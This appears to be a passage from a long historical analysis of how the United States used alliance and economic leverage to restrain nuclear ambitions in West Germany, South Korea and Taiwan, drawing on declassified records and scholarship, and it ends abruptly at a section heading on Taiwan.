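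Bonn then moved closer to Washington. In May the Bundestag approved the French treaty only with a preamble that reaffirmed West Germany's commitment to NATO and close ties with the United States, and in August West Germany signed the treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Kennedy offered West Germany a share in a NATO nuclear fleet, and said in Frankfurt that June that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Germany's.

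This sequence is good evidence for Gerzhoy's argument because it includes a warning, an assurance and a change of course. However, American intelligence had found no weapons programme for the warning to stop. The embassy in Bonn reported in July 1962 that the Germans had no deliberate intention of starting one, though some of their leaders kept the possibility "at back of their minds". In May 1963 the White House ordered the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission to look for signs of nuclear cooperation with France. An intelligence estimate that June found no indications of plans for a German bomb, and a State Department report found no evidence of a secret programme with the French. The pressure therefore seems to have closed off a possible route through France and got Bonn to repeat an old promise, which is a smaller achievement than stopping a programme.

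American military policy also weakened the assurance. Under Kennedy's doctrine of "flexible response", NATO would first meet a limited Soviet attack with conventional forces. Strauss objected that this might tempt Moscow to launch one. In October 1963 the United States flew an armoured division's troops across the Atlantic to show how fast it could reinforce Europe. But if troops could arrive that quickly, Washington might decide it could keep them at home. Lanoszka thinks the exercise did nothing to calm German fears.

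### The Multilateral Force

Kennedy offered a NATO fleet, the Multilateral Force (MLF), made up of surface ships armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several member countries, with an American veto over firing. He told the Soviet foreign minister that one purpose was to make the Germans less likely to press for nuclear weapons of their own. He wrote to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that if the plan failed, the Germans would move in "much more dangerous directions". Privately, he doubted that the Germans would like the plan once they saw how little they were getting for their money.

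Bonn liked the proposed Multilateral Force (MLF) because the fleet would tie American nuclear weapons to Europe and reduce West Germany's inferiority to Britain and France. German ministers also used American fears to argue for it. They said that the MLF would strengthen moderate leaders at home, and Strauss warned that discrimination might one day produce "a new kind of Führer" who would get the bomb. These arguments gave Bonn some leverage over Washington, even though it had no nuclear weapons programme to give up.

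Hardly anyone else wanted the MLF fleet. Britain preferred its own deterrent, de Gaulle saw the plan as a way to tie Europe to the United States, and smaller allies doubted that it was worth the cost. The Soviet Union refused to sign any nonproliferation treaty that allowed the fleet, and a Soviet diplomat said that contact with the weapons would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease". In December 1964, two months after China's first nuclear test, President Lyndon Johnson agreed to "gradually bury" the MLF, in Schrafstetter's words. Johnson was no less worried about Germany than Kennedy had been, and that same month he warned the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, that some German teenager could become "a little Hitler" if the allies did not settle the country's status.

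Bonn did not get a clear answer for almost two years. In December 1965 Johnson was still assuring Adenauer's successor, Ludwig Erhard, that the MLF was compatible with a nonproliferation treaty. The following July the head of the American disarmament agency, William Foster, told German ministers that he saw no point in continuing to insist on it. In October 1966 Secretary of State Dean Rusk decided to show the Soviets new treaty language that excluded the MLF before showing it to the Germans. Erhard had staked his prestige on the MLF, and Schrafstetter thinks the superpowers' agreement contributed to his fall that autumn.

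Miller reads Gerzhoy's evidence as showing that dropping the MLF undermined the American assurance and revived Bonn's interest in nuclear weapons. That fits Gerzhoy's theory, but it also shows how much more assurance Bonn wanted beyond the American troops and dual-key weapons it already had.

In December 1966, NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group instead of a shared fleet, with West Germany as a permanent member. Officials called this the "software" solution, in contrast to the "hardware" of a fleet. Members discussed targets, deployments and the circumstances in which NATO might use nuclear weapons. West Germany gained regular access to American planning, with almost no damage to relations with Moscow, but it did not gain ownership of any nuclear weapon or the power to launch one.

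### The dispute over paying for the troops

American soldiers in West Germany changed their dollars into marks to spend locally. The dollars accumulated at the German central bank, which could exchange them for American gold. Lanoszka reports that the foreign exchange cost of the troops rose from $345 million in 1956 to $749 million in 1962, while West German gold reserves grew by about 135 percent. Washington wanted Bonn to "offset" this cost by spending the same amount on American weapons. Bonn complained that the weapons were outdated.

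The most explicit threats to withdraw troops came in this dispute. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, warned that the United States would reduce its forces if Bonn did not pay and offered to keep them there if it did. In September 1966 Erhard went to Washington to ask for more time, but Johnson refused. Erhard's coalition broke up over the budget a few weeks later. The next government settled the matter in 1967 with a promise from the central bank not to convert its dollars into gold and with purchases of American government bonds. The United States still brought home about 35,000 troops.

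The threat to withdraw troops did sway Bonn, at least partly, but Washington was using it to demand money. Using the same threat to secure nuclear restraint would have been awkward, because the dispute had already shown Bonn that it could lose troops over a late payment, whatever it did about the bomb. Lanoszka concludes that Washington had trouble using its economic power even to get the payments, let alone nuclear commitments. In his account, Washington needed German help with its own deficit, a form of reverse dependence, and West Germany was becoming too rich to fear American sanctions much.

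### The struggle over the treaty

The new chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, led a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, with the Social Democrat Willy Brandt as foreign minister. The coalition was divided over the NPT. Brandt supported it, while Strauss, now finance minister, feared that it would leave Germany "boxed in". *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (Malin, 1967), a State Department paper for Johnson's trip to Adenauer's funeral, traced the German objections to Bonn's unspoken reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons for ever while Moscow still blocked reunification. Bonn also resented that Washington had gone to the Soviets first.

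Malin described patient consultation, with no threat to remove troops, and the Germans had requested most of the latest changes to the draft treaty. An earlier draft would have imposed IAEA inspections automatically if the agency failed to agree within three years on how to check the work of Euratom, the European Community's own nuclear inspectorate. On 19 April 1967, Bonn proposed a replacement that kept the deadline but dropped the automatic inspections, and Washington accepted it the next day. The draft also moved the right to peaceful nuclear energy from the preamble into the body of the treaty.

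Washington told Bonn that, in its interpretation, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still let allies plan together for nuclear war and host American weapons. It would also let a future European federation inherit the arsenal of a member such as France, but would not let a looser multilateral body receive one. Kiesinger reportedly also wanted a time limit of perhaps 15 years to win over his own party. The April 1967 draft had no time limit, but the final treaty had an initial term of 25 years.

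Even with these concessions, Kiesinger did not sign the treaty when it opened in July 1968. American pressure then eased. In February 1969 President Richard Nixon told his officials not to press other countries to join, and he named West Germany specifically. After the election that September, Brandt formed a coalition with the Free Democratic Party that had a majority of only twelve seats. He signed the treaty in November. Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*, lists the conditions that Bonn attached: NATO's collective security had to remain undisturbed, the American nuclear guarantee had to continue, and the treaty must not hinder European union. West Germany ratified it in 1975.

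### What restrained Bonn?

The change of government explains the signing better than American coercion does. Kiesinger had the same alliance, about the same number of American troops and more pressure from Washington, but he did not sign. Brandt signed within weeks of taking office, in a year when Washington had stopped pushing. He wanted better relations with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and signing removed one of their main complaints. Lanoszka also attributes the final decision mostly to domestic politics. Kiesinger might have signed eventually, since Malin expected "tremendous" international pressure, but a different result in the close election would probably have at least delayed the signing.

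The election cannot explain why West Germany had no bomb by 1969, because Christian Democratic chancellors had governed for the whole period. Gerzhoy's argument is stronger on this question. Adenauer "staked everything on the United States", in the words of his biographer Hans-Peter Schwarz, and hardly needed American officials to tell him what a secret programme might put at risk. Kennedy's warnings in 1963 made the danger clearer.

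But West Germany also faced other obstacles. De Gaulle had ended the only joint project, and a purely German one would have broken the 1954 promise and risked discovery. The Soviet reaction would also have been dangerous. Lanoszka accepts the historian Marc Trachtenberg's argument that Khrushchev started the Berlin crisis of 1958 because he feared that Bonn would gain access to nuclear weapons. If so, a German programme might have led to war before it produced a bomb.

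Lanoszka also doubts that Bonn ever meant to build its own bomb, though he describes the 1957–58 project as a brief pursuit of one. Both claims can hold if Adenauer wanted a share in a European arsenal and, after 1958, mainly wanted to keep others unsure of his intentions. If so, American threats limited West Germany's option to build a bomb more than they stopped a plan to build one. Lanoszka concedes that without NATO, West Germany might have had a full weapons programme. The alliance therefore probably mattered a great deal, both because it met most of Bonn's need for protection and because Bonn could lose it. There is weaker evidence that explicit threats added much.

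### What Germany kept

West Germany renounced nuclear weapons but kept most of the means to make them. In 1970 the political scientist George Quester estimated that within several years its power reactors could produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year. That March, a few months after Brandt's government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany agreed with Britain and the Netherlands to develop centrifuge enrichment together. By 1976 it had seven power reactors running and twelve under construction, along with reprocessing and enrichment capabilities. It also sold sensitive nuclear technology to Brazil in the mid-1970s, over American objections.

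All this was legal under the NPT, and West Germany had helped to write the treaty's safeguards and its guarantee of peaceful use. American pressure had left West Germany as a hedging state under inspection. Germany has since closed its reprocessing plant and its power reactors, but it still has a working enrichment plant at Gronau. When Germany reunified in 1990, it again renounced the manufacture, possession and control of nuclear weapons, in a treaty with the four wartime allies. To build a bomb now, it would have to break or leave both that treaty and the NPT.

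### The debate since 2025

German politicians largely dropped the nuclear question after 1969. It returned gradually over the past decade, and Payne finds that interest rose most after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and Donald Trump's re-election in 2024. In February 2025, days before the election that made him chancellor, Friedrich Merz said Germany should discuss nuclear protection with France and Britain. A year later, at the Munich Security Conference, he announced he had begun talks with President Emmanuel Macron on European nuclear deterrence within NATO.

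Merz and Macron met again in July 2026 at the Nörvenich air base to advance their nuclear cooperation, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Merz und Macron wollen Nuklear-Kooperation vorantreiben* (2026). Merz said Germany would take part in a French nuclear exercise late in the year, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Merz* (2026). The German government says both countries fully meet their NPT obligations, as the Bundestag's *Verpflichtungen nach Nichtverbreitungsvertrag (NVV)* (2026) reported on 30 November.

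In January 2026 Brigadier General Frank Pieper, the director of strategy at the armed forces' leadership academy, called for German tactical nuclear weapons, and some members of the far-right party Alternative for Germany want a national bomb. One survey found Germans evenly split on whether the country needs its own nuclear weapons, though others found a majority against. Payne doubts that Germany will leave the NPT under present conditions. DW's *Weapons, war and wavering trust* (2026) reports a Körber Foundation survey in which most Germans wanted their country to stay neutral between the United States and China, a sign that Germans are distancing themselves from Washington more broadly.

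Payne observes that the German debate is almost entirely about whether Washington would use its forces to defend Europe, not whether those forces are strong enough. He cites the British politician Denis Healey, who used to say that deterring the Russians took five percent credibility, but reassuring the Europeans took ninety-five. More weapons would do little to ease that doubt. Payne wants Washington to stop disparaging its allies but keep demanding that they spend more on defence.

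Doubt about the American guarantee reduces American leverage in two ways. A threat to withdraw troops if Germany seeks the bomb loses force when Germans expect the troops to leave anyway. And if France can replace part of the American guarantee, Germany loses less when Washington withdraws its protection. The second effect is still small, because France has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and insists that its president alone decides on their use. After the 2027 election, that president could be someone much less interested in protecting Germany. If Germany came to doubt both protectors, it would have more reason to want its own bomb than Adenauer had, and it could cite Bonn's 1969 conditions as an argument for reopening the question.

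## South Korea since 1974

South Korea is a better test of American leverage than West Germany because its military already had a nuclear weapons programme when Washington began to press South Korea to stop. The country also relied on American loans to build its nuclear power stations, and Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery.

### Why Park wanted a bomb

President Park Chung Hee, a general who took power after a coup in 1961, lost confidence in American protection over several years. In January 1968 North Korean commandos raided the presidential residence, the Blue House, and within days North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo*. The United States spent most of a year negotiating the crew's release. In 1970, despite Park's strong objections, the Nixon administration decided to withdraw a division, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. The historian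 Se Young Jang, cited in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017), considers this withdrawal a major catalyst of Park's decision to seek the bomb.

Nixon approached China in 1971 without consulting Seoul. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) summarises work by Sung Gul Hong, who argues that Park had some leverage while the United States depended on South Korean soldiers in Vietnam, but lost it when the war ended. In June 1975, two months after Saigon fell, Park told American journalists that if the United States removed its nuclear umbrella, "we have to start developing our nuclear capability to save ourselves".

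Park had already begun work on a nuclear weapon by then. According to a June 1978 CIA report cited by Hayes and Moon, design work started in 1972, when the Agency for Defense Development had one physicist on it, helped by an explosives technician. Park authorised a proper design effort, named Project 890, in December 1974. About fifty people worked on the nuclear warhead, and by mid-1976 more than 250 were working on a missile to carry it.

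Park made the decision alone after a vague briefing, without a written study of the costs and benefits. The CIA thought the warhead group "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence". It also concluded that Park wanted the ability to build a bomb but had not decided to build one. In 1974, American diplomats had heard a more alarming account, in which Park told Korean journalists that he had ordered bombs to be ready by 1977.

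### How the French plant exposed the programme

The programme had no source of plutonium. A 1956 agreement barred South Korea from reprocessing American-supplied fuel without American consent, and in January 1972 American opposition blocked its first attempt to buy reprocessing technology, from American and Japanese companies. According to Choi and Lee's *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (2024), Seoul approached the French atomic energy commission, the CEA, in May 1972 and signed a contract for a reprocessing plant with the French company SGN in April 1975. It was also negotiating with Canada for power reactors that run on natural uranium, so that it would not need enriched fuel from the United States, and for a research reactor of the type that had supplied the plutonium for India's test.

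American officials learned that South Korea was trying to buy equipment for a nuclear weapons programme. In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted nuclear weapons eventually. In November a French diplomat confirmed to the Americans that France was negotiating to sell South Korea a plant for separating plutonium. Richard Lawless, a junior CIA officer in Seoul, discovered the secret programme and noted early in 1975 that "something is clearly afoot", according to the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear Part II* (2017). American officials later calculated that the French plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium a year if it ran without interruption, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

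Canada acted first, making its reactor sale conditional on South Korea ratifying the NPT, which Seoul had signed in 1968. South Korea ratified in the spring of 1975. Jang, in *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime*, finds that Canadian pressure was decisive, because by early March, before the United States applied serious pressure, the South Korean government had agreed to ratify. Ratification put the future plant under inspection but also gave Seoul a good legal argument for having one.

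### The loan

South Korea was buying its second American reactor, Kori 2, from Westinghouse, and wanted a $132 million loan from the Export-Import Bank, the US government's export lender, and another $117 million in credits and guarantees to pay for it. Congress could object to the financing, and on 24 June 1975 Thomas Rees, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, wrote to the bank's president. He warned that Congress would "likely find it most inadvisable to proceed with the financing" unless South Korea promised not to acquire its own reprocessing plant.

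Congress had also agreed to postpone hearings on the loan until the administration was satisfied with the arrangements for South Korea's spent fuel. The State Department saw the delay as an opportunity, and on 2 July it proposed to tell Seoul that it could lose the loan over the plant and to ask it to cancel the project. In return, Washington would support a reprocessing plant shared by several East Asian countries. Officials also considered threatening to oppose all further American reactor sales, but thought this unnecessary for the moment and possibly counterproductive.

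Secretary of State Henry Kissinger did not accept the proposal at first. Habib, Vest and Lord proposed it again in August in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, guessing that he had been reluctant to put "undue pressure on an already uncertain ally". Lodal and Elliott, of the National Security Council staff, complained in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing* that the State Department assumed it could keep the dispute separate from the defence of South Korea. They expected Seoul to postpone the plant if it had to do so to get its reactors, but they were pessimistic about the longer term because South Korea would still have its reasons for wanting a bomb.

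France had no objection to a cancellation if somebody repaid the $4 million SGN had already spent. In a second memorandum, Lodal and Elliott could find no good way for Washington to repay it, since Congress would regard a payment to the French as "buying them off". Habib and his colleagues expected South Korea to absorb the cost, which was far smaller than the credits at stake. They thought the approach had a reasonably good chance of success, and Kissinger approved it.

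### Seoul refuses

Seoul did not give up the plant as soon as the optimists had expected. On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, told the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, that the plant was for study and research and that Seoul could not cancel it without losing credibility with France. He pointed out that Japan was doing the same thing and had not even ratified the NPT. Sneider reported that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". Sneider replied to Lho that Japan was not on the demilitarised zone, the fortified border with North Korea, and that Washington had to consider how China, the Soviet Union and North Korea would react.

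Later that month the IAEA's board approved inspection arrangements for the French plant. Sneider tried again on 25 September. According to The Korea Times (2008), he said Seoul could have its Canadian reactor if it gave up the plant. In October the South Korean ambassador in Washington conceded that the figure of 20 kilograms a year was "devastating" and that his government might have to cancel. But on 23 October Lho again told Sneider cancelling was impossible, though he welcomed American inspectors.

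In their November paper *Korean Reprocessing*, Habib and Lord (1975) tried to explain these refusals. They thought that Park wanted a nuclear option because he doubted American protection, and that he expected Washington to back down and provide the loans anyway. He also seemed to believe he could buy reactors elsewhere. France was discussing the sale of two, and Habib and Lord acknowledged that such alternatives reduced American leverage.

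The CIA's later report supports their guess about Park's expectations. Blue House staff had studied Israel, which kept receiving American military aid while Washington suspected it of building a bomb, and concluded that the United States would eventually tolerate a South Korean capability too. This fits Miller's view that sanctions can halt a programme when the government running it has underestimated them. The report is also rare evidence of what such a government expected, although it comes from American intelligence and not from South Korean files.

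Habib and Lord recommended a blunter warning that if Seoul went ahead, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for the $249 million and future nuclear cooperation would suffer. They ruled out cutting off fuel already under contract, ending private nuclear trade, or making "threats to our political and security relationship". But they wanted diplomats to keep stressing that cancellation was key to the overall relationship. This would tell Seoul that the alliance might suffer, without threatening to withdraw American troops.

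Sneider wanted to offer Park more reassurance. He suggested asking for a pause of two or three years, at least implicitly accepting that South Korea might want nuclear weapons one day, and offering to discuss what would happen if American nuclear protection ever ended. His superiors feared that this would condone the programme and let Park use it as blackmail against future troop withdrawals. The State Department's scientific bureau, by contrast, questioned how far Washington could legitimately push an NPT member to abandon a small plant that the treaty allowed.

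On 2 December Kissinger chose the stronger warning, to be delivered to the prime minister and then, if necessary, to Park. When a South Korean vice-minister asked what nuclear help the United States would offer, Kissinger suspected a delaying tactic. In a cable of 19 December, *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), the State Department told Sneider to go to Park as soon as possible unless Seoul agreed to cancel. If Park cancelled, Washington would discuss helping South Korea make its own reactor fuel from imported uranium, but it wanted his assurance before going into detail.

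By 14 January 1976, Deputy Prime Minister Nam Duck-woo was telling Sneider that Seoul had come a "long way" towards reversing its position. The State Department's *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976) records that Nam asked for more time and for assurances of American help. Sneider replied that the visit of an American delegation on 22 January should be enough for Seoul to cancel the French contract immediately. Nam worried most about Canada, which had begun to object strongly to the French plant. The Canadian reactor agreement was due to be signed by 26 January, according to a clearer copy of the cable at the National Security Archive. South Korea cancelled the contract with France that month. Kissinger agreed with the Canadian foreign minister, Allan MacEachen, that they had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S.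 Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

### What moved Seoul in January 1976

The most concrete American threat was the loss of the loan, but this was not enough by itself, since Seoul knew about the threat by September and still refused twice. The threat was believable because Congress was likely to block the money whatever Kissinger preferred, even though it had not yet passed the sanctions laws that Miller emphasises. South Korea also stood to lose much more than one loan. By 1978 it had committed about $5 billion to American-type reactors, and the Export-Import Bank was financing most of that. If the French had been able to replace American finance on that scale, the threat would have been much weaker.

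Canada added a deadline. It also made US pressure over the loan harder to ignore, because Canada was the obvious alternative supplier of reactors and was now asking for the same thing as Washington.

Choi and Lee give most weight to France's role. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with French missiles and nuclear weapons, and was willing to give up the South Korean sale to get it. But the CEA and Gaullist politicians supported the sale and would have attacked him for cancelling a contract on American orders. So he delayed his approval and asked President Gerald Ford to get Seoul to cancel instead. SGN told a South Korean official between 10 and 12 December 1975 that the French president was holding up the project because he doubted Seoul's peaceful intentions. Choi and Lee conclude that Seoul gave up once it realised that France would not deliver.

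This was denial by a supplier, and it would have worked even on a government that did not fear American sanctions. Washington obtained it through leverage over France, by offering help that Paris wanted. The timing supports Choi and Lee, because Seoul softened within weeks of the news from SGN. But the warnings from Washington and Ottawa became more serious in the same weeks, and Nam talked to Sneider about the Canadian deadline and American assurances. Seoul probably softened both because the French delay made the plant hardly worth holding out for and because holding out put the loan and the Canadian reactor at risk.

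Some historians think Park had for some time been willing to give up the plant and was trying to get more in return. If so, he did not get much. American and South Korean officials met in February and June 1976 to discuss further nuclear help, but did not go on to revise the agreement that restricted reprocessing.

The influence of American protection in January is harder to assess than that of any other source of US leverage. US officials had decided not to threaten that protection explicitly, but Park hardly needed a threat to see that a quarrel with Washington was dangerous. The role of protection was clearer later in the year.

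### The suspension in December 1976

Project 890 continued for eleven months after the French contract ended. Hayes and Moon report that during 1976 American officials told the Blue House and the cabinet directly that the programme threatened the alliance, and that the American military delivered a threat to cut off support for nuclear power. Some South Korean officials, including people in the foreign ministry and the economic planning board, had already turned against the project in late 1975, mainly because it endangered the alliance.

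American protection also looked firmer than it had for years. In August 1975 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had discussed the defence of the South with Park, and American commanders had revised their war plan to strike north quickly if war came. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in a dispute over a tree in the border zone. The United States responded more strongly than Park had expected. It sent warships and flew B-52 bombers on daily practice runs that North Korean radar could see, while soldiers cut the tree down.

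Hayes and Moon think these demonstrations of commitment were the main reason Park backed down. Together with the warnings, they are a good example of what Gerzhoy recommends, which is combining a threat to leave with a promise to stay. But the timing is odd if reassurance was the main cause, because Park suspended the project in December, a month after Americans had elected Jimmy Carter, who had promised to bring the ground troops home.

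According to the CIA, Park was also more willing to stop because the weapons developers had performed badly and he had no immediate need for a bomb. The loss of the French plant must have mattered too, since a warhead design was of little use without plutonium. His government therefore had less and less to give up in response to American threats.

### What survived

On 26 January 1977, within a week of taking office, Carter ordered a plan to remove American nuclear weapons from South Korea. He also intended to withdraw the Second Infantry Division. By May, South Korean officials and newspapers were openly discussing a nuclear option, which the CIA took as an attempt to reassure the public and pressure Carter. In September the missile engineers got permission to resume work, and they began test flights in April 1978.

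Park did not restart the nuclear work in the same way, but he went back to hedging. In June 1978 the CIA found no evidence that South Korea was designing a weapon, stockpiling bomb material, or trying to acquire enrichment or reprocessing. But the former warhead designers were now studying high explosives, work that would be useful if the programme resumed, and South Korea had bought lasers that might be able to separate uranium isotopes.

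Carter's withdrawal plan is therefore mixed evidence on the effects of abandonment. It revived South Korean interest in a bomb, as Lanoszka would predict, but not a bomb programme. The plan was also barely carried out. By Hayes and Moon's count, only about 1,500 troops left before Carter reversed the policy in 1979, and in 1978 the two countries set up a combined command that would bring American forces into any war from the start. South Korea's nuclear talk probably contributed little to the reversal, since Hayes and Moon say the American officials who fought the withdrawal did so for wider strategic reasons.

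Park's intelligence chief assassinated him in October 1979, and General Chun Doo-hwan seized power. Chun badly wanted recognition from the new Reagan administration. He cut back the nuclear research institute and scrapped what was left of the weapons and missile work. He depended on Washington for legitimacy as well as protection, which probably gave the United States more leverage over him than it had ever had over Park.

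Even then, some scientists broke the rules. In 2004 South Korea admitted to the IAEA that researchers had secretly separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982 and enriched less than a gram of uranium with lasers in 2000. Both amounts were far too small for a bomb, and the government said it had not authorised the work. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the Security Council. The experiments are weak evidence that South Korea still wanted weapons, but better evidence that American pressure and international inspection had not ended sensitive research.

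Lanoszka regards South Korea as an easy target, which seems right. It needed American troops, arms and reactor finance at the same time, its project was going badly, and France and Canada were willing to help Washington. Few clients since have been so vulnerable to US pressure, although Taiwan, which Washington was pressing in a similar way, came close. Yet suspending the project took about sixteen months from Sneider's first request, and ending the remaining work took several more years. The pressure did prevent the most important purchase, and South Korea still has no bomb. A less dependent state, or one with a willing supplier, would have been much harder to stop.

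### Seoul's new demands

North Korea has since built its own nuclear weapons, which gives South Koreans a stronger reason to want them than Park had. Geopolitical Monitor's *The Secret History of South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, written before the 2024 US election, put public support for a South Korean bomb at 60 to 70 percent. It attributed this support to the North's arsenal and to fear that Donald Trump would reduce or withdraw the US troops in South Korea. South Korea could also build a bomb faster now. Burr cites estimates from around 2016 that a first device would take between six months and a year and a half.

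In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that South Korea might need its own nuclear weapons if the threat grew. In April he and President Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration. The United States promised to consult Seoul about nuclear planning through a new Nuclear Consultative Group and to send a nuclear-armed submarine on a visit, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT. South Korea gained a voice in planning but no control over the weapons, much as West Germany did in 1966. Talking about a bomb had again brought a client some extra assurance.

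Seoul has also sought nuclear technology that Washington refused it in the 1970s. According to Choi and Lee, a 2015 nuclear agreement relaxed some of the old restrictions and opened the way to enriching uranium up to 20 percent, though South Korea still needed American consent. The Trump administration went further in a November 2025 joint statement with President Lee Jae Myung's government, in which it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea and approved South Korean nuclear-powered attack submarines. Such submarines make inspection harder because the IAEA's standard agreements let a state take nuclear material out of normal inspection while it fuels a military vessel.

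Washington did not set the terms of these concessions alone, because it also depended on South Korea, and on a larger scale than it ever had under Park. The same statement covered $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States, including $150 billion for shipbuilding, an industry in which the United States badly needs help.

US leverage over South Korea has changed since 1975. South Korea now designs and exports reactors, so a threat to withhold one reactor loan would mean little. American troops still matter a great deal, but Lanoszka's objection to threatening their withdrawal is stronger now that the North has nuclear weapons. Seoul may also doubt that Washington would punish it at all, since Trump took a relaxed view of a possible South Korean bomb during his 2016 campaign.

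Reactor fuel is probably the best economic lever left. Hayes and Moon warned in 2011 that if South Korea built a bomb, it would lose its uranium from Australia and Canada and its enrichment services from the United States and other suppliers. With its own enrichment plant, South Korea would no longer need foreign enrichment services, but it would still have to import uranium.

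## Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme, 1967 to 1988

The United States stopped Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme in 1977 and again in 1988. Between those dates, it withdrew recognition of Taiwan's government and ended their mutual defence treaty. South Korea kept its alliance throughout, so Taiwan is the better case for judging what American pressure could achieve without a formal defence commitment.

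### A weapons programme around a research reactor

China tested its first nuclear device in October 1964, fifteen years after Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists lost the civil war and withdrew to Taiwan. Taipei feared the weapon, and it also feared that the United States would now hesitate to defend Taiwan, as Farley (2019) explains in *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*. Cheung, in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, dates the start of a secret nuclear weapons project to 1966. The military's Chungshan institute ran the project, and Chang Hsien-yi, a young army captain, began work there in 1967.

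The military institute planned to buy a heavy-water reactor, a plant to make the heavy water and another to separate plutonium, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), nominally a civilian body, shared the military institute's site and security fence. After failing to get a reactor from West Germany, Taiwan bought one from Canada, and construction began at INER in 1969. The reactor was the same model as the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. It ran on natural uranium, so Taiwan did not need the United States to enrich its fuel.

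*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) summarises the declassified American record. In November 1972 the CIA estimated that the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year, and that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a device. But it doubted that Taiwan would test or stockpile weapons, because Taiwan would risk provoking Beijing and losing American protection.

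Taiwan still needed a way to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. In October 1973 American officials learned that it had approached Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. A team of American experts visited Taiwan and warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk. The foreign minister replied that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea, but William Gleysteen, an American diplomat on the team, would not guarantee that it had.

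Taiwan's diplomatic position made it unusually dependent on Washington in nuclear matters. It had joined the NPT, but it lost its UN seat to Beijing in 1971 and could not get the inspection agreement that the treaty requires. In a memorandum, Van Doren, an official at the US arms control agency, described Taiwan's efforts to get one as "totally frustrated". Inspections took place instead under an arrangement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA. Van Doren also proposed raising the issue of reprocessing when Taiwanese officials came to Washington to discuss fuel for their third and fourth power reactors.

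### The first round, 1976 to 1978

In mid-1976 American embassies reported that Taiwan was again negotiating for a reprocessing plant, and the IAEA's head of safeguards, Rudolph Rometsch, found signs at INER of secret reprocessing work. In September the State Department, which now believed it had "conclusive evidence" that Taiwan was secretly trying to get the technology, demanded that "no reprocessing take place on Taiwan". Taipei agreed within days. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, tried to obscure the issue when Ambassador Leonard Unger pressed him, but promised to end work on a pilot plant. His cabinet publicly renounced both nuclear weapons and reprocessing technology.

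Taiwan kept this promise for less than four months. By early January 1977 the State Department had learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing. American experts visited that month and concluded that much of INER's work had "far greater relevance" to explosives than to power. Then an official, probably an IAEA inspector, reported an exit from the reactor's spent-fuel pond that the inspection system did not cover. Nobody had found any fuel missing, but someone could have removed some unseen.

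On 26 March the Carter administration told Unger to demand much more than a promise about one plant. Taiwan was to

- put all its present and future nuclear facilities and materials under its civil nuclear agreement with the United States,
- end all work on plutonium, enrichment and heavy-water production,
- suspend the research reactor and send its plutonium to the United States, and
- avoid anything else that Washington, after consultation, judged useful for a nuclear explosive.

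Chiang accepted in April. By early May Taiwan had cancelled its reprocessing deal, shut down the reactor and closed INER's "hot laboratory", which could separate small amounts of plutonium. A Taiwanese official put the laboratory's capacity at about 15 grams a year, according to Taipei Times (1999). The official reason for the reactor shutdown was routine maintenance, and only a few people at INER knew that this was a cover story.

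Burr mentions no penalty for refusing in his account of Unger's instructions. But Taiwan could work out what it might lose. American companies were building its power reactors with help from the US Export-Import Bank, and in May a Taiwanese official was in Washington to discuss the licence for the first reactor. Unger also saw a danger in the planned break with Taipei, because Taiwan's nuclear conduct would probably depend on how secure it felt.

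The inspection terms were much more intrusive than the NPT's. The State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977) lists the conditions for restarting the reactor. Taiwan would pay to ship all its spent fuel to a site the United States chose, and the IAEA would seal the fuel in dry storage until then. American officials would have "unlimited access" to every nuclear facility. Taiwan would also convert the reactor, if research showed this was practicable, to uranium enriched to about 20 percent, which contains less uranium-238 than natural uranium and so produces less plutonium.

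Another American team came in July 1978 and found research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, a possible route to enrichment. The team was most suspicious of the Chungshan institute, whose director had not wanted the visit. By then the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act had given Washington an explicit threat to make. In a letter reproduced in the State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Chiang, now president, that the laser work had raised serious doubts about the pending export licence for Taiwan's fifth power reactor. He wrote that another such case would require Washington to consider "termination of nuclear exports".

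Chiang complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He replied within a week that his government had "no intention whatsoever" of developing nuclear weapons and was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production.

### Recognition ends, but the inspections continue

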